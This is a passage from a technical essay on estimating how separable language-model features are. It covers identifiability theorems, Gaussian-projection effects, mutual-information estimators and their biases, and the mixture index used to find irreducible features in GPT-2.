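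The separability index cannot use this shortcut because it requires the mutual information at the best rotation as well as the rotation itself, and that value includes J(f). Two features can have the same best axes and equally non-Gaussian coordinates, yet differ greatly in how much dependence remains. *Least Dependent Component Analysis Based on Mutual Information* addresses this problem for ICA in general. It observes that real data rarely split into strictly independent components, and that most researchers ask whether the components are independent but not how dependent they are. It uses mutual information to measure the remaining dependence, much as the index does for a single feature.

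### When independent parts are unique

A rotation that achieves a mutual information of zero may not be the only one that does. Whether it is depends on whether the underlying variables are Gaussian, because of the Darmois-Skitovich theorem, which Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich published separately in 1953. According to the theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian or constant.

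For a rotation in two dimensions the argument is short. Let u₁ and u₂ be independent, with finite variances, and suppose that after a rotation by θ the new coordinates v₁ and v₂ are also independent. The characteristic function of a variable u is the average of exp(iωu), as a function of ω, and it determines the distribution. For independent variables, the logarithms of these functions add. Writing ψ₁ and ψ₂ for the logarithms belonging to u₁ and u₂, and g₁ and g₂ for those belonging to v₁ and v₂, we get

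ψ₁(ω₁ cos θ − ω₂ sin θ) + ψ₂(ω₁ sin θ + ω₂ cos θ) = g₁(ω₁) + g₂(ω₂).

Differentiating once with respect to ω₁ and once with respect to ω₂ makes the right-hand side vanish. Unless θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, what remains is

ψ₁″(ω₁ cos θ − ω₂ sin θ) = ψ₂″(ω₁ sin θ + ω₂ cos θ).

The two arguments can vary independently, so both second derivatives must equal the same constant. Then ψ₁ and ψ₂ are quadratic, as they are for Gaussians, and the two variances are equal. *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* (Pavan and Miranda, 2018) outlines the proof for any number of variables and any weights. In that general case, the functions could be polynomials of higher degree, but a separate theorem rules out every degree above two.

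This result implies that, for a two-dimensional feature that varies in every direction, the curve of mutual information against angle can touch zero at most once per quarter turn. The exception is an isotropic Gaussian, for which the curve is zero at every angle. An elongated Gaussian has exactly one zero per quarter turn.

If a distribution is round, meaning it looks the same from every angle, and its perpendicular coordinates are independent, it must be an isotropic Gaussian. This is the Herschel-Maxwell theorem, named after John Herschel and James Clerk Maxwell. A round feature with any other profile therefore has an index above zero, as the disc does. Pavan and Miranda mention that Maxwell studied the link between independence and the Gaussian while working on the velocities of molecules.

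For more than two sources, Comon used the Darmois-Skitovich theorem to prove the condition mentioned earlier, that at most one source may be Gaussian. If two sources are Gaussian, any rotation in their shared plane after whitening gives another independent pair, so the original pair cannot be identified from the data. A single Gaussian source does not create this ambiguity because there is no other Gaussian source to rotate it with.

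Language models are more likely to contain independent groups of dimensions (subspaces) than fully independent single dimensions. A circle for the days of the week would be one such group. Gutch and Theis (2012) point out in *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* that because the split into indivisible subspaces is unique, the data determine the subspaces' sizes and an analyst does not have to choose them. *Convolution Skew-$t$ Distributions* (2026), which relies on their version of the theorem, lists the theorem's conditions as finite covariance and subspaces that are non-Gaussian and irreducible under linear maps.

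Theis also considered data with a Gaussian part. The largest Gaussian subspace that is independent of the rest can be separated uniquely, and the remainder then splits uniquely into irreducible groups. Within the Gaussian subspace, after whitening, every choice of independent axes is equally good. If ten dimensions contain a four-dimensional Gaussian part, we can use the statistics of the activations to identify those four dimensions as a block, but not to determine how to divide them.

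He also tested what happens when the groups are larger than an algorithm is designed for. He mixed a two-dimensional irreducible source with a one-dimensional one and ran three standard ICA algorithms 100 times. No run recovered the original mixing matrix, but two of the algorithms found the correct subspaces, even though they search for single independent directions.

All these theorems assume exact independence, which real activations seldom have. Ribot and colleagues prove that the sources are still identifiable in general if every pair is mean independent, meaning that knowing one source does not change the expected value of the other. If even one pair fails this condition, the sources are no longer identifiable in general. Two signals that share a common strength can be mean independent without being fully independent. A large magnitude in one makes a large magnitude in the other more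 likely, but does not help predict its sign. The signals then have positive mutual information, but their directions can still be unique.

The phrase "in general" excludes some important cases. One criterion of Ribot and colleagues requires each source to have a different fourth cumulant, which reflects the weight of a distribution's tails and is zero for a Gaussian. The coordinates of a disc are mean independent but have equal fourth cumulants, so they correctly fail to meet the criterion, since a disc has no preferred axes.

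### Most projections look nearly Gaussian

In 1984, Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved that, under mild conditions, most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. Roughly, the data vectors must have similar lengths, and most pairs of them must be nearly perpendicular. The result is related to the central limit theorem, because projecting onto a random direction adds up small contributions from many coordinates, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian.

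To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a representation with 768 dimensions, as in the smallest GPT-2 model, consists of 384 independent circles of equal size, each in its own plane. Each of these planes has an infinite index. For a random plane, where the variables are nearly Gaussian, the third and fourth cumulants give a good approximation to negentropy, a method that *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) traces to Comon. By this approximation, a typical random plane has a negentropy of about five millionths of a bit, and its index cannot exceed its negentropy. We could not distinguish such a small value from zero with any realistic sample of activations.

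A low index in an arbitrary plane is therefore weak evidence that the representation consists of independent parts, because it is the expected result even for a representation full of circles. The index is informative when another method has already proposed a subspace that might contain a feature, as Engels and colleagues do by grouping sparse autoencoder directions. A high index is informative in any plane, since few planes would produce one by chance. Projection pursuit, a family of methods for exploring high-dimensional data, uses the same reasoning to search for the projections that look least Gaussian.

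Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that a sum of finitely many independent variables is Gaussian only if every variable in it is Gaussian. The circles therefore keep the distribution in nearly every plane from being exactly Gaussian, but the difference is far too small to measure.

Real activations may also violate the conditions. If a few directions carry most of the variance, they dominate a random projection, which can then take on the shape of the data along those directions. If the vectors differ greatly in length, a typical projection looks like a mixture of wide and narrow Gaussians. Its two coordinates are then dependent, because when one is large, the vector is probably long and the other coordinate has a wider spread. The index can therefore be above zero in a random plane even if the data contain no circle or other distinctive shape.

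### Representations trained to be Gaussian

Some training methods push the whole representation towards an isotropic Gaussian. For example, a variational autoencoder compresses each input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it, while a penalty keeps the distribution of codes close to an isotropic Gaussian. To the extent that the penalty succeeds, the index of the whole code is near zero, whatever the code represents.

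*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) makes the isotropic Gaussian an explicit target for networks that learn from unlabelled data. Such a network receives several views of the same image, such as different crops, and learns to predict one view's activation vector from another's. Without a further constraint, it could succeed by giving every image the same vector.

Balestriero and LeCun argue for this target because nobody knows which tasks the network will later be used for. They compare representations with the same total variance. If the variance differs between directions, a regularized linear readout has a larger bias on at least one task than it would with equal variance, and the estimates of an unregularized linear readout vary more from sample to sample. For two kinds of nonlinear readout, they find that only the isotropic Gaussian minimizes the bias.

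The SIGReg penalty enforces the Gaussian target by projecting a batch of vectors onto random directions and comparing each projection with a standard normal distribution. This works in principle because a distribution is an isotropic Gaussian with variance 1 exactly when every one-dimensional projection is standard normal. *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026) applies the same penalty to molecules, using 1,024 random directions.

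If training reached the target exactly, the mutual information between any two perpendicular subspaces would be zero under every rotation, whether the network had learned a great deal about images or nothing useful. The index would therefore be uninformative when applied to the whole representation.

It could still be informative for individual features, because their distributions cover only the inputs on which they are active. A ring can be part of a Gaussian cloud if the other points fill in the space around it. If a feature is active on a fraction q of inputs, its density at any point is at most 1/q times the density of the whole cloud. Its negentropy J(f) is therefore at most log₂(1/q) bits, and so is its index, because S(f) ≤ J(f). This limit is 1 bit for a feature that is active on half the inputs and 6.6 bits for one that is active on 1% of them, so it does not rule out a high index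 for rare circular features.

Trained networks do not reach the Gaussian target. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, tested SIGReg on batches of 256 vectors confined to a subspace and then optimized to pass the test. The test accepted every batch confined to 48 of 64 dimensions and 90% of those confined to 32. Using more random directions did not help, but the test rejected the 48-dimensional batches when they contained 1,024 vectors.

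Their explanation resembles Diaconis and Freedman's result. When a Gaussian cloud fills only r of d dimensions, its variance along a random direction is nearly the same as that of a full cloud. This value fluctuates across directions with a variance of 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)), which is 0.010 for 48 of 64 dimensions. Estimating it from n points adds sampling noise with a variance of about 2/n, or 0.008 for 256 points and 0.002 for 1,024. With 256 points, the noise is almost as large as the fluctuation, so the missing dimensions are hard to detect.

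Das and Chaudhari also found that the length of a LeJEPA vector depends on its direction, whereas the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian. Images whose views disagree, often because the images are ambiguous, have shorter vectors. This happens because the prediction part of the training objective penalizes disagreement between views less when the vectors are short.

Neither finding proves that the index of these representations is above zero. A Gaussian confined to fewer dimensions still has an index of zero, and so does an elongated Gaussian, in which length also depends on direction. Whitening the vectors first would remove this ambiguity, because length and direction are independent in a whitened Gaussian. If length still depended on direction after whitening, the distribution would not be Gaussian, but its index could still be zero, as it is for the square.

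It is uncertain whether developers will keep aiming for the isotropic Gaussian. Das and Chaudhari object that Balestriero and LeCun's argument for linear readouts concerns the worst case over all possible tasks, while natural tasks have structure that an uneven representation can exploit. In one comparison on 100 image classes, a linear classifier reached 78.9% accuracy with SIGReg. It reached 80.0% with a penalty that separately enforced the Gaussian lengths, the uniform directions and the independence of the two, and 81.0% without the independence requirement. Representations trained without that requirement would have nearly uncorrelated coordinates but would not be Gaussian. The Gaussian formula would give a value close to zero for any two of those coordinates, and only an estimate of the full mutual information could show whether they depend on each other.

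## Estimating the measure from a finite sample

The index values given so far come from formulas for known distributions. For a real feature, researchers have only a sample of activation vectors and must estimate the mutual information from it. The estimation error can be larger than the difference between the index values for a square and a disc, and it depends on the method, the sample size and the shape of the feature.

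### Binning the plane

Engels and colleagues estimate the index of a two-dimensional feature in these steps:

1. Subtract the mean from all points.
2. Divide by the points' root mean square distance from the origin and multiply by √2, so that the variances of the two coordinates average 1.
3. Rotate the points by one of 1,000 angles.
4. Clip the points to a 6 by 6 square around the origin and divide it into 40 by 40 cells, each 0.15 wide.
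5. Take the share of points in each cell as p(a, b), add up the columns and rows to get p(a) and p(b), and put all three into the formula for mutual information.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every angle and keep the smallest result.

The formula in step 5 would be exact for the true cell probabilities, but the shares in a sample differ from them by chance. Suppose a and b are independent and all 1,600 cells are equally likely. With 5,000 points, the average cell holds about three, but some hold none and others hold seven. This unevenness raises the result just as real dependence would, so the estimate is too high.

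An entropy computed from observed shares is too low by about (K − 1)/(2N) nats on average, where K is the number of occupied cells and N is the number of points. George Miller published this approximation in 1955. Mutual information adds the entropies of a and b and subtracts their joint entropy, so its first-order bias is

(K_ab − K_a − K_b + 1)/(2N) nats,

where K_ab, K_a and K_b are the numbers of occupied cells, columns and rows. If all 1,600 cells are occupied and N is 5,000, this is 1,521/10,000 = 0.152 nats, or 0.22 bits. The true index of a disc is only 0.209 bits.

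Most features do not fill the square. After the scaling in step 2, a uniform disc has a radius of 2 and touches about 610 cells in 28 columns and 28 rows, which gives a bias of 0.08 bits. Kraskov and colleagues warn that the first correction term is often insufficient and that the full series of corrections diverges for finite N. Engels and colleagues' formula contains no correction.

### What the grid hides

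Binning can also make the estimate too low, because it hides structure smaller than a cell. A noiseless circle has an infinite index, but after scaling it spans only 20 columns and 20 rows of the grid, so the estimate is about 2.4 bits however many points there are. Two rings much thinner than a cell get nearly the same score, even if one is ten times as thick as the other.

Elongated features lose more detail because step 2 divides both coordinates by the same number. If the standard deviation is ten times as large in one direction as in the other, the smaller standard deviation is 0.14 after scaling, which is less than the width of a cell. Nearly all the points then lie in about six rows, so the grid cannot show finer patterns in the narrow direction.

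The table gives approximate results in bits for four shapes, each at one angle, before taking the minimum. The square's sides are aligned with the axes.

| Feature | True index | Grid, unlimited data | Grid, 5,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform square | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Isotropic Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Uniform disc | 0.209 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Circle without noise | infinite | 2.4 | 2.4 |

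For the disc, the two errors partly cancel. The square and the Gaussian are both perfectly separable, but the Gaussian scores more than twice as high as the square because its tails spread over more cells.

Taking the minimum over 1,000 angles biases the result downward. Each angle's estimate has a random error, and the smallest estimate is likely to be one whose error is negative. With 5,000 points from an independent pair that fills the grid, the standard deviation of this error is about 0.008 bits. Neighbouring angles put most points in the same cells, so the 1,000 angles give far fewer than 1,000 independent estimates. The minimum is therefore probably only a few hundredths of a bit too low, much less than the upward bias. A researcher can avoid this downward bias by choosing the angle on one half of the data and estimating the mutual information on the other half.

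### Checking against a Gaussian sample

Every Gaussian has an index of zero, so a researcher can test any estimation code on Gaussian data. The researcher draws a Gaussian sample with the same covariance matrix and number of points as the feature, runs it through the same steps, and repeats this perhaps a hundred times. Any value above zero is an error of the procedure. The covariance has to match because an elongated cloud occupies fewer cells than a round one.

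Small samples inflate the score. An isotropic Gaussian is perfectly separable, but on the 40 by 40 grid it scores about 0.02 bits with 50,000 points and more than 1 bit with 500. Engels and colleagues treat features above half a bit as probably not separable, so the 500-point sample would fail their test. Rarely active features supply fewer points, so they would score higher than common ones even if they were equally separable. Averaging the scores from several planes, as the researchers do for GPT-2, does not remove the bias, because the bias raises every plane's score.

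The Gaussian score shows whether a feature stands out from zero, but subtracting it is not a reliable correction. For the disc, subtraction would leave 0.25 − 0.19 = 0.06 bits, far below the true value. Shuffling gives a closer correction. At a given angle, the researcher keeps the values of a and b but pairs them at random, which removes any dependence between them and preserves each one's distribution. A shuffled disc scores about 0.1 bits, and subtracting this from 0.25 leaves 0.15, close to the 0.17 the grid would give with unlimited data.

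### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov and colleagues replaced the fixed grid with neighbourhoods that are small where points are dense and large where they are sparse. Their method is known as KSG, after the initials of Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. It has three steps:

1. For each point, find its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two points is the larger of their differences in a and in b. Call this distance r.
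2. Count the other points whose value of a is within r of the point's own value, and call their number n_a. Count n_b in the same way.
3. Average over all points and compute

I = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_a + 1) + ψ(n_b + 1)] nats.

The digamma function ψ is close to the logarithm for large numbers and corrects for chance when the counts are small. With logarithms in its place, each point would contribute roughly

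log { (k/N) / [(n_a/N)(n_b/N)] }.

This compares the share of points in a small square with the share expected if a and b were independent. For example, if N = 100, k = 1, n_a = 5 and n_b = 3, the exact formula gives a contribution of 1.06 nats, or 1.53 bits. The final estimate is the average of such contributions, many of which can be negative.

The derivation starts from an entropy estimator by Kozachenko and Leonenko, which estimates the density around a point from the distance to its k-th neighbour. Applying it separately to a, b and the pair would use different distances, and the errors would not cancel. Kraskov and colleagues therefore take the distance r from the pair and use it for a and b as well.

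In their simulations, the estimate for independent variables was zero apart from random error, for every distribution they tried. They conjecture that this holds for all distributions but have no proof. The property is valuable because mutual information is zero when variables are independent, and the binned estimate lacks it. They recommend a k of 2 to 4 for most purposes, but allow values up to about N/2 for testing independence, because a larger k reduces random error.

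Changing the units of the variable a or stretching it smoothly leaves the true mutual information unchanged, but it can affect the estimate. On one strongly skewed distribution, KSG failed on the raw values and worked very well on their logarithms. Rounding can also make neighbour counts ambiguous, because it gives many points identical coordinates. Kraskov and colleagues recommend adding noise of about 10⁻¹⁰ to rounded data. Activations stored with 16 bits per number may need this too.

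They also tested a ring-shaped distribution, which resembles the circular features in language models. Their results disagreed seriously with values that other researchers had calculated partly by formula. They could not explain the difference, but noted that the published values seemed to approach zero as the hole in the ring closed. The true mutual information cannot approach zero there, because the two coordinates of a filled round shape of this kind are still dependent.

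### Strong dependence and many dimensions

KSG assumes that the density is constant within each small neighbourhood. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) shows that this assumption fails when one variable nearly determines the other. The points then lie close to a line, so a square that contains k neighbours is mostly empty.

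For two variables, one version of the KSG estimate provably cannot exceed ln(N − 1) + (k − 1)/k nats, where N is the number of points and k is the number of nearest neighbors used. With 5,000 points and k = 1, the limit is 8.5 nats, or 12.3 bits. The number of points needed therefore grows exponentially with the mutual information, and simulations required many more points than the minimum implied by this limit.

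A ring whose thickness is a hundredth of its radius has an index of about 5.5 bits. With 5,000 points, a square that holds three neighbours is narrower than the ring's thickness, so the assumption is reasonable. With 500 points, the square is several times as wide as the ring's thickness, and the estimate will be too low. This error would not make the ring look separable, but it would distort a comparison between two rings of different thickness.

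Gao and colleagues correct for this by fitting a small rotated rectangle to each point's neighbours and using its area in place of the upright rectangle's. The rotated rectangle is usually smaller even when the density is uniform, so they apply the correction only if the ratio of the areas falls below a threshold. A later paper, *Estimating Mutual Information by Local Gaussian Approximation* (2015), objects that this threshold is heuristic and that the method has no theoretical guarantee, and instead fits a Gaussian to the density around each point.

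KSG also works for subspaces with several coordinates, and Huang and Hahn rely on it in their method for dividing activation space. But Carrara and Ernst (2023), in *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search to Calculate Mutual Information in High Dimensions*, warn that its estimate can fall well below the true value after only a few dimensions if the variables are noisy or strongly correlated. Adding a coordinate that carries no new information leaves the true value unchanged but lowers the estimate, because it increases the distances between neighbouring samples. Carrara and Ernst search for the subset of variables with the highest KSG estimate. This makes sense if KSG only underestimates, but choosing the highest of many noisy estimates can itself produce an overestimate.

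A low KSG estimate is weaker evidence of independence in high dimensions than in two dimensions. A researcher can test whether the estimator is missing dependence by adding a known dependence to the data and checking whether the estimate rises by the right amount.

### Neural estimators

A neural estimator turns the problem into one of telling real pairs from false ones. Mutual information neural estimation (MINE), which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a network T that gives each pair (a, b) a score. Real pairs come from the same activation vector, and false pairs combine parts of different vectors. Training maximizes

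average of T over real pairs − ln (average of exp T over false pairs).

If the averages are exact, the Donsker-Varadhan inequality ensures that this quantity never exceeds the mutual information in nats. The two are equal if T is the logarithm of p(a, b)/(p(a) p(b)) plus a constant.

Contrastive estimators such as InfoNCE use a related task, in which a network must pick the b that is paired with a given a from a batch of K candidates. The estimate, in nats, is ln K minus the average classification loss. Since the loss cannot be negative, the estimate cannot exceed ln K, which is 8 bits for a batch of 256.

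*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows that any method that must work for all distributions has a similar limit. In MINE, a few very rare pairs can dominate the average of exp T. An event with probability 1/N has at least a 1/4 chance of being missing from a sample of N. A reliable lower bound must allow for such an unseen event, which limits the bound to about ln N.

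The general proof for the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions, p and q, uses the same idea. It replaces q with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. The divergence between p and this mixture is at most ln N. But at least a quarter of samples from the mixture contain no points from p, and these are indistinguishable from samples from q. A method that is reliable for the mixture must therefore also return a value of at most ln N for q in nearly all cases, however large the true divergence is.

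McAllester and Stratos prove a limit on any procedure that, whatever the distribution, returns a value below the true mutual information with at least 99% probability. Given N ≥ 50 samples, that value will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with at least 96% probability. For 5,000 samples, the limit is 22 nats, or 32 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples. The theorem contradicts an earlier claim that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. McAllester and Stratos attribute that claim to an error in its proof.

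The limit hardly matters for a two-dimensional feature with an index of 1 or 2 bits, but it matters for claims about whole layers, which might share hundreds of bits. It applies only to guaranteed lower bounds, so an estimate that relies on assumptions about the distribution can exceed it and still be correct. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator that fits one model to *a* alone and another to *a* given *b*, then subtracts the second estimated entropy from the first. Both entropy estimates tend to be too high, so the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound, but it outperformed the lower-bound methods in the paper's synthetic tests.

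Neural estimators can also be unstable. Hu and Príncipe (2026), in *A Stable Neural Statistical Dependence Estimator for Autoencoder Feature Analysis*, attribute MINE's instability partly to the false pairs, since a batch of N vectors can produce N² of them. They avoid false pairs by using two networks, one for each variable, and approximating the density ratio by a sum of products of the networks' outputs. The result is a Rényi measure of dependence, which is zero exactly when Shannon's mutual information is zero but has different values otherwise, so it is not comparable with the figures in bits given here.

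For a noise-free autoencoder, the estimated dependence between the input and the learned code grew without limit during training, as expected when the true value is infinite. Adding Gaussian noise with a variance of 10⁻⁴ to the code gave stable values, but these depend on the chosen variance, so a report should state it.

### Gaussian mixtures and flows

Another approach is to fit a smooth density to the points and compute its mutual information. *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability* (Piras, Peiris and colleagues, 2023) does this with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several Gaussian distributions. The method, GMM-MI, starts with one Gaussian and adds more until the fit to held-out data stops improving noticeably. It tries several random starting points for each number of Gaussians to avoid poor fits.

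Once the number of components is fixed, GMM-MI draws new samples from the data with replacement (bootstrapping) and fits a mixture to each. It computes the mutual information of each fitted mixture by random sampling and reports the mean and standard deviation of these values. If one Gaussian is enough, the method reduces to the Gaussian formula. Otherwise, extra components capture the dependence that one Gaussian does not capture.

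Piras and colleagues tested the Gaussian-mixture method on samples from a Gaussian with a correlation of 0.6, using 500 samples at each of three sizes between 200 and 20,000 points. The average error was well below the reported standard deviation, which fell in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the sample size. Stretching one variable nonlinearly did not change these results. The tests favour the method, because a Gaussian mixture can describe a Gaussian exactly. A thin ring or a disc with a sharp edge would need many components, and with few data the method might stop adding them too early.

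Bootstrapping biases some estimators upward. A resampled dataset contains duplicates, which KSG treats as extremely close neighbours. With 200 points, this made the average KSG estimate too high by a factor of 4, while GMM-MI stayed accurate. A safer way to see how much KSG estimates vary is to draw smaller samples without replacement. The problem is milder for binned estimates, where resampling roughly doubles their existing upward bias.

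The researchers also applied GMM-MI to the codes of trained networks. A variational autoencoder compressed 480,000 images of simple objects into six numbers each, and the researchers used a tenth of the images to estimate the mutual information between these numbers. It was below 10⁻⁴ nats for every pair except one, which had 0.04 ± 0.01 nats, or about 0.06 bits. Both numbers in that pair carried information about the object's shape and size. The bias of a 40 by 40 grid with 5,000 points would hide a dependence this small. The researchers also analyzed about 7,000 stellar spectra, compared their results with earlier ones from 40-bin histograms, and suggested that using so many bins may have overestimated the mutual information.

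Normalizing flows are a more flexible alternative. A flow is an invertible network that transforms complicated data into a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. *Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows* (2024) applies separate flows to the two variables, which leaves their mutual information unchanged. The covariance formula then gives the exact value if the transformed pair is jointly Gaussian. If only the separate distributions are Gaussian, it gives the lower bound described earlier, so a low value is weak evidence of independence unless the researcher also checks the joint distribution.

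### Sliced mutual information

Sliced mutual information avoids high-dimensional estimation. It projects a onto a random direction in its subspace, does the same for b, estimates the mutual information between the two resulting numbers, and averages over many random pairs of directions. Like ordinary mutual information, it is zero exactly when a and b are independent, but it needs far less data in high dimensions.

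*Curse of Slicing* (Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) argues that sliced mutual information is nonetheless a misleading measure of how strong a dependence is. Suppose a and b are Gaussian with d independent coordinates each, and each coordinate of a has correlation ρ with the matching coordinate of b. As ρ approaches 1, a determines b and the mutual information becomes infinite, but the sliced value rises only to 1 bit for d = 2 and 0.085 bits for d = 10. It stays low for d = 10 because two random directions in a ten-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular, so the projections of a and b mostly reflect different coordinates.

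The measure can also rank two cases in the wrong order. Semenenko and colleagues passed two forms of a five-dimensional signal through a noisy channel. The coordinates carried different information in the whitened form but were nearly copies of one another in the other form.

| Form of the signal | Mutual information | Sliced mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Whitened | 7.48 nats (10.8 bits) | 0.17 nats (0.25 bits) |
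| Nearly identical coordinates | 3.04 nats (4.4 bits) | 1.82 nats (2.6 bits) |

The sliced measure favours repeated information because any random direction picks it up. A network trained on handwritten digits to maximize the measure learned codes that collapsed within ten passes through the data.

Choosing the best directions instead of averaging over random ones helps only partly. For Gaussians, the best single pair of directions captures only the largest canonical correlation. Slicing can therefore detect dependence between two large subspaces, but a small value does not mean that they are nearly independent. Slicing has no effect on a two-dimensional feature, because each part is already a single number.

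### Tests with known answers

An estimator's reliability is easiest to judge on data whose mutual information is known exactly. Researchers long tested estimators mostly on Gaussians and a few other two-variable distributions. In *Beyond Normal* (2023), Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues created more varied tests by applying invertible transformations to each variable in distributions with known mutual information, which changes a distribution's shape but not its mutual information. Their tests covered long tails, high dimensions, strong dependence and cases in which only a few coordinates interact. They concluded that the choice of estimator should depend on which of these difficulties the data present.

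Semenenko and colleagues later drew on this approach, using 10,000 samples and 128 random projections, to show that sliced mutual information levels off early for several non-Gaussian distributions too. *Multimodal Datasets with Controllable Mutual Information* (2025) also builds on it, offering test data that combine different kinds of signal and have adjustable mutual information.

None of these tests closely resembles a language model's features, which may form noisy rings, clusters or cones. An interpreter can build a more relevant test by generating as many artificial points as there are in the real sample, with a shape similar to the feature's and a known index. If the estimator misses the known value by 0.2 bits, a result of 0.3 bits on the real feature could be mostly estimation error.

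### A disputed case: independence in speech

A recent study of speech shows how much estimators can disagree. In *Quantifying Dimensional Independence in Speech*, Kashyap, Schuller and Pathirana (2026) asked whether the emotional, linguistic and pathological information in speech is independent. They computed 28 acoustic features for emotion, 33 for language and 16 for illness from 500 samples in each of six collections of recordings.

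Kashyap and colleagues combined MINE and KSG with a third method, CLUB, intended as an upper bound. CLUB trains a network to predict b from a, then compares the log-probability of the real b with that of randomly chosen ones. Across the three pairs of feature groups, the average estimates were 0.00 nats from MINE, 0.07 to 0.14 nats (0.10 to 0.20 bits) from CLUB, and 0.21 to 0.26 nats (0.30 to 0.38 bits) from KSG. The final values, a weighted average of the three methods, were 0.10 to 0.12 nats (0.14 to 0.17 bits). They conclude that the three kinds of information are nearly independent, and contrast this with values of 0.69 to 1.96 nats (1.0 to 2.8 bits) in earlier work.

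The estimates do not support such a firm conclusion. The KSG estimate is above CLUB's supposed upper bound for all three pairs, so at least one of the two is wrong. CLUB is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if its network has learned the true conditional distribution. If the network ignored its input a, it would assign the same average log-probability to real and random partners, and CLUB would return zero however strong the dependence. With 500 samples and dozens of features, the network may well have learned poorly. MINE's value of zero is a lower bound, so it is consistent with any amount of dependence. The narrow gap between MINE and CLUB could therefore mean that both networks learned little.

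The choice of data may matter even more. The emotional and pathological groups share some measurements, including measures of voice quality. If both groups were measured on the same recording, these shared continuous values would make the true mutual information infinite. But the emotional, linguistic and pathological recordings come from different collections, and Kashyap and colleagues do not explain how they matched recordings across collections. If the matching was arbitrary, the groups are independent by construction, and the result is not evidence about speech.

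These figures are not enough to determine how much of the gap to earlier work comes from the estimators and how much from the features. On the same features, the three estimators differ by at most 0.26 nats, less than half of the smallest gap between the new final values and the earlier ones, which is 0.57 nats. This suggests that the data differ too, but all three estimators could also be giving values that are too low. The earlier values are cited to the papers that introduced MINE and CLUB, which are not studies of the same speech features, so the comparison may not be meaningful. A fair comparison would apply every estimator to both sets of features, taken from the same recordings, and repeat the calculation with shuffled pairs.

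### What to report with an estimate

A reported value can be interpreted only alongside the number of points used to estimate it. For activations, this number can overstate the evidence, because neighbouring tokens in a text have related activation vectors. A sample of 5,000 tokens from ten documents contains less independent evidence than 5,000 tokens each from a different document. The bias formulas and most error bars assume independent points, so researchers should state how many documents they used and resample whole documents rather than single tokens.

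The report should also name the estimator and its settings, such as the number of bins, the number of neighbours k for KSG, or the training details for a neural estimator. It should describe the preprocessing too, including centring, scaling, clipping, whitening, added noise and the rule for deciding when a feature is active. Each of these choices can change the estimate, and some also change the true mutual information.

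The baseline is the average score that the same code gives Gaussian samples with the same size and covariance as the data. For the disc, a useful report might be: "0.25 bits at the best of 1,000 angles, from 5,000 independent points in 40 by 40 bins; matched Gaussian samples average 0.19 bits." This shows readers that most of the score could be bias. The uncertainty should cover both the variation between samples and the choice of rotation, so the search for the best angle has to run again on every resampled dataset.

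## Features that never occur together, and the search for irreducible features in GPT-2

A high separability index means that no rotation splits a feature into independent parts, but the feature may still be a mixture of several separate features. Suppose a model has one direction for each of three equally common dog breeds, and every passage about dogs concerns exactly one breed. If the "beagle" coordinate is on, the other two must be off, so the coordinates are strongly dependent. Yet a researcher could describe the beagle direction without mentioning the poodle direction. Mutual information alone cannot distinguish this case from a circle, where neither coordinate means much without the other. Engels and colleagues therefore added a second test, which looks for features that never occur together.

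### Mixtures and the mixture index

Engels and colleagues call a feature a mixture if some rotation and shift gives its distribution the form

p(a, b) = w q(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) r(a, b), with 0 < w < 1.

The factor δ(b) makes b equal to 0 throughout the first term, so only a varies on a fraction w of the active inputs. On the remaining active inputs, the feature takes values that never occur on the first group of inputs.

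In real activations, noise keeps b from being exactly zero. The mixture index allows for this:

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ).

The maximum runs over all directions v and shifts c, and the probability and the average are taken over the active inputs. In two dimensions, the condition defines a narrow band around a line, and the index is the largest share of points that any such band contains. The width of the band is proportional to the points' root mean square distance from the line, so changing the units doesn't change the index. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and find the best band by gradient descent, using a smooth approximation to the count of points inside it.

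The three breeds form the corners of an equilateral triangle. At the best rotation, two corners share a value of one coordinate while the other coordinate still identifies all three, so the separability index is 0.918 bits, well above the half-bit threshold for separability. But two of the three corners lie on a line, which gives a mixture index of 0.667. GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a heptagon, for which the best band contains only two of the seven corners.

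The table gives both indices for ideal shapes without noise, with ε = 0.1. Engels and colleagues rank features by the score in the last column.

| Points | Separability index S (bits) | Mixture index M | S × (1 − M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three corners of an equilateral triangle | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.31 |
| Seven corners of a heptagon | 1.95 | 0.286 | 1.39 |
| Twelve corners of a regular polygon | 1.58 | 0.25 | 1.19 |
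| Filled equilateral triangle | 0.443 | about 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Uniform disc | 0.209 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Taken literally, the definition makes even the heptagon a mixture, because two of its corners lie on a line and the other five do not. Only the graded index distinguishes the heptagon from the triangle, and the cutoff is uncertain. Engels and colleagues describe a synthetic feature with 17.84% of its points in the band as unlikely to be a mixture and one with 25.90% as likely to be one, although they label the second feature irreducible in the same figure. An exact heptagon has 28.6% of its points in the band, and a continuous circle has about 22%.

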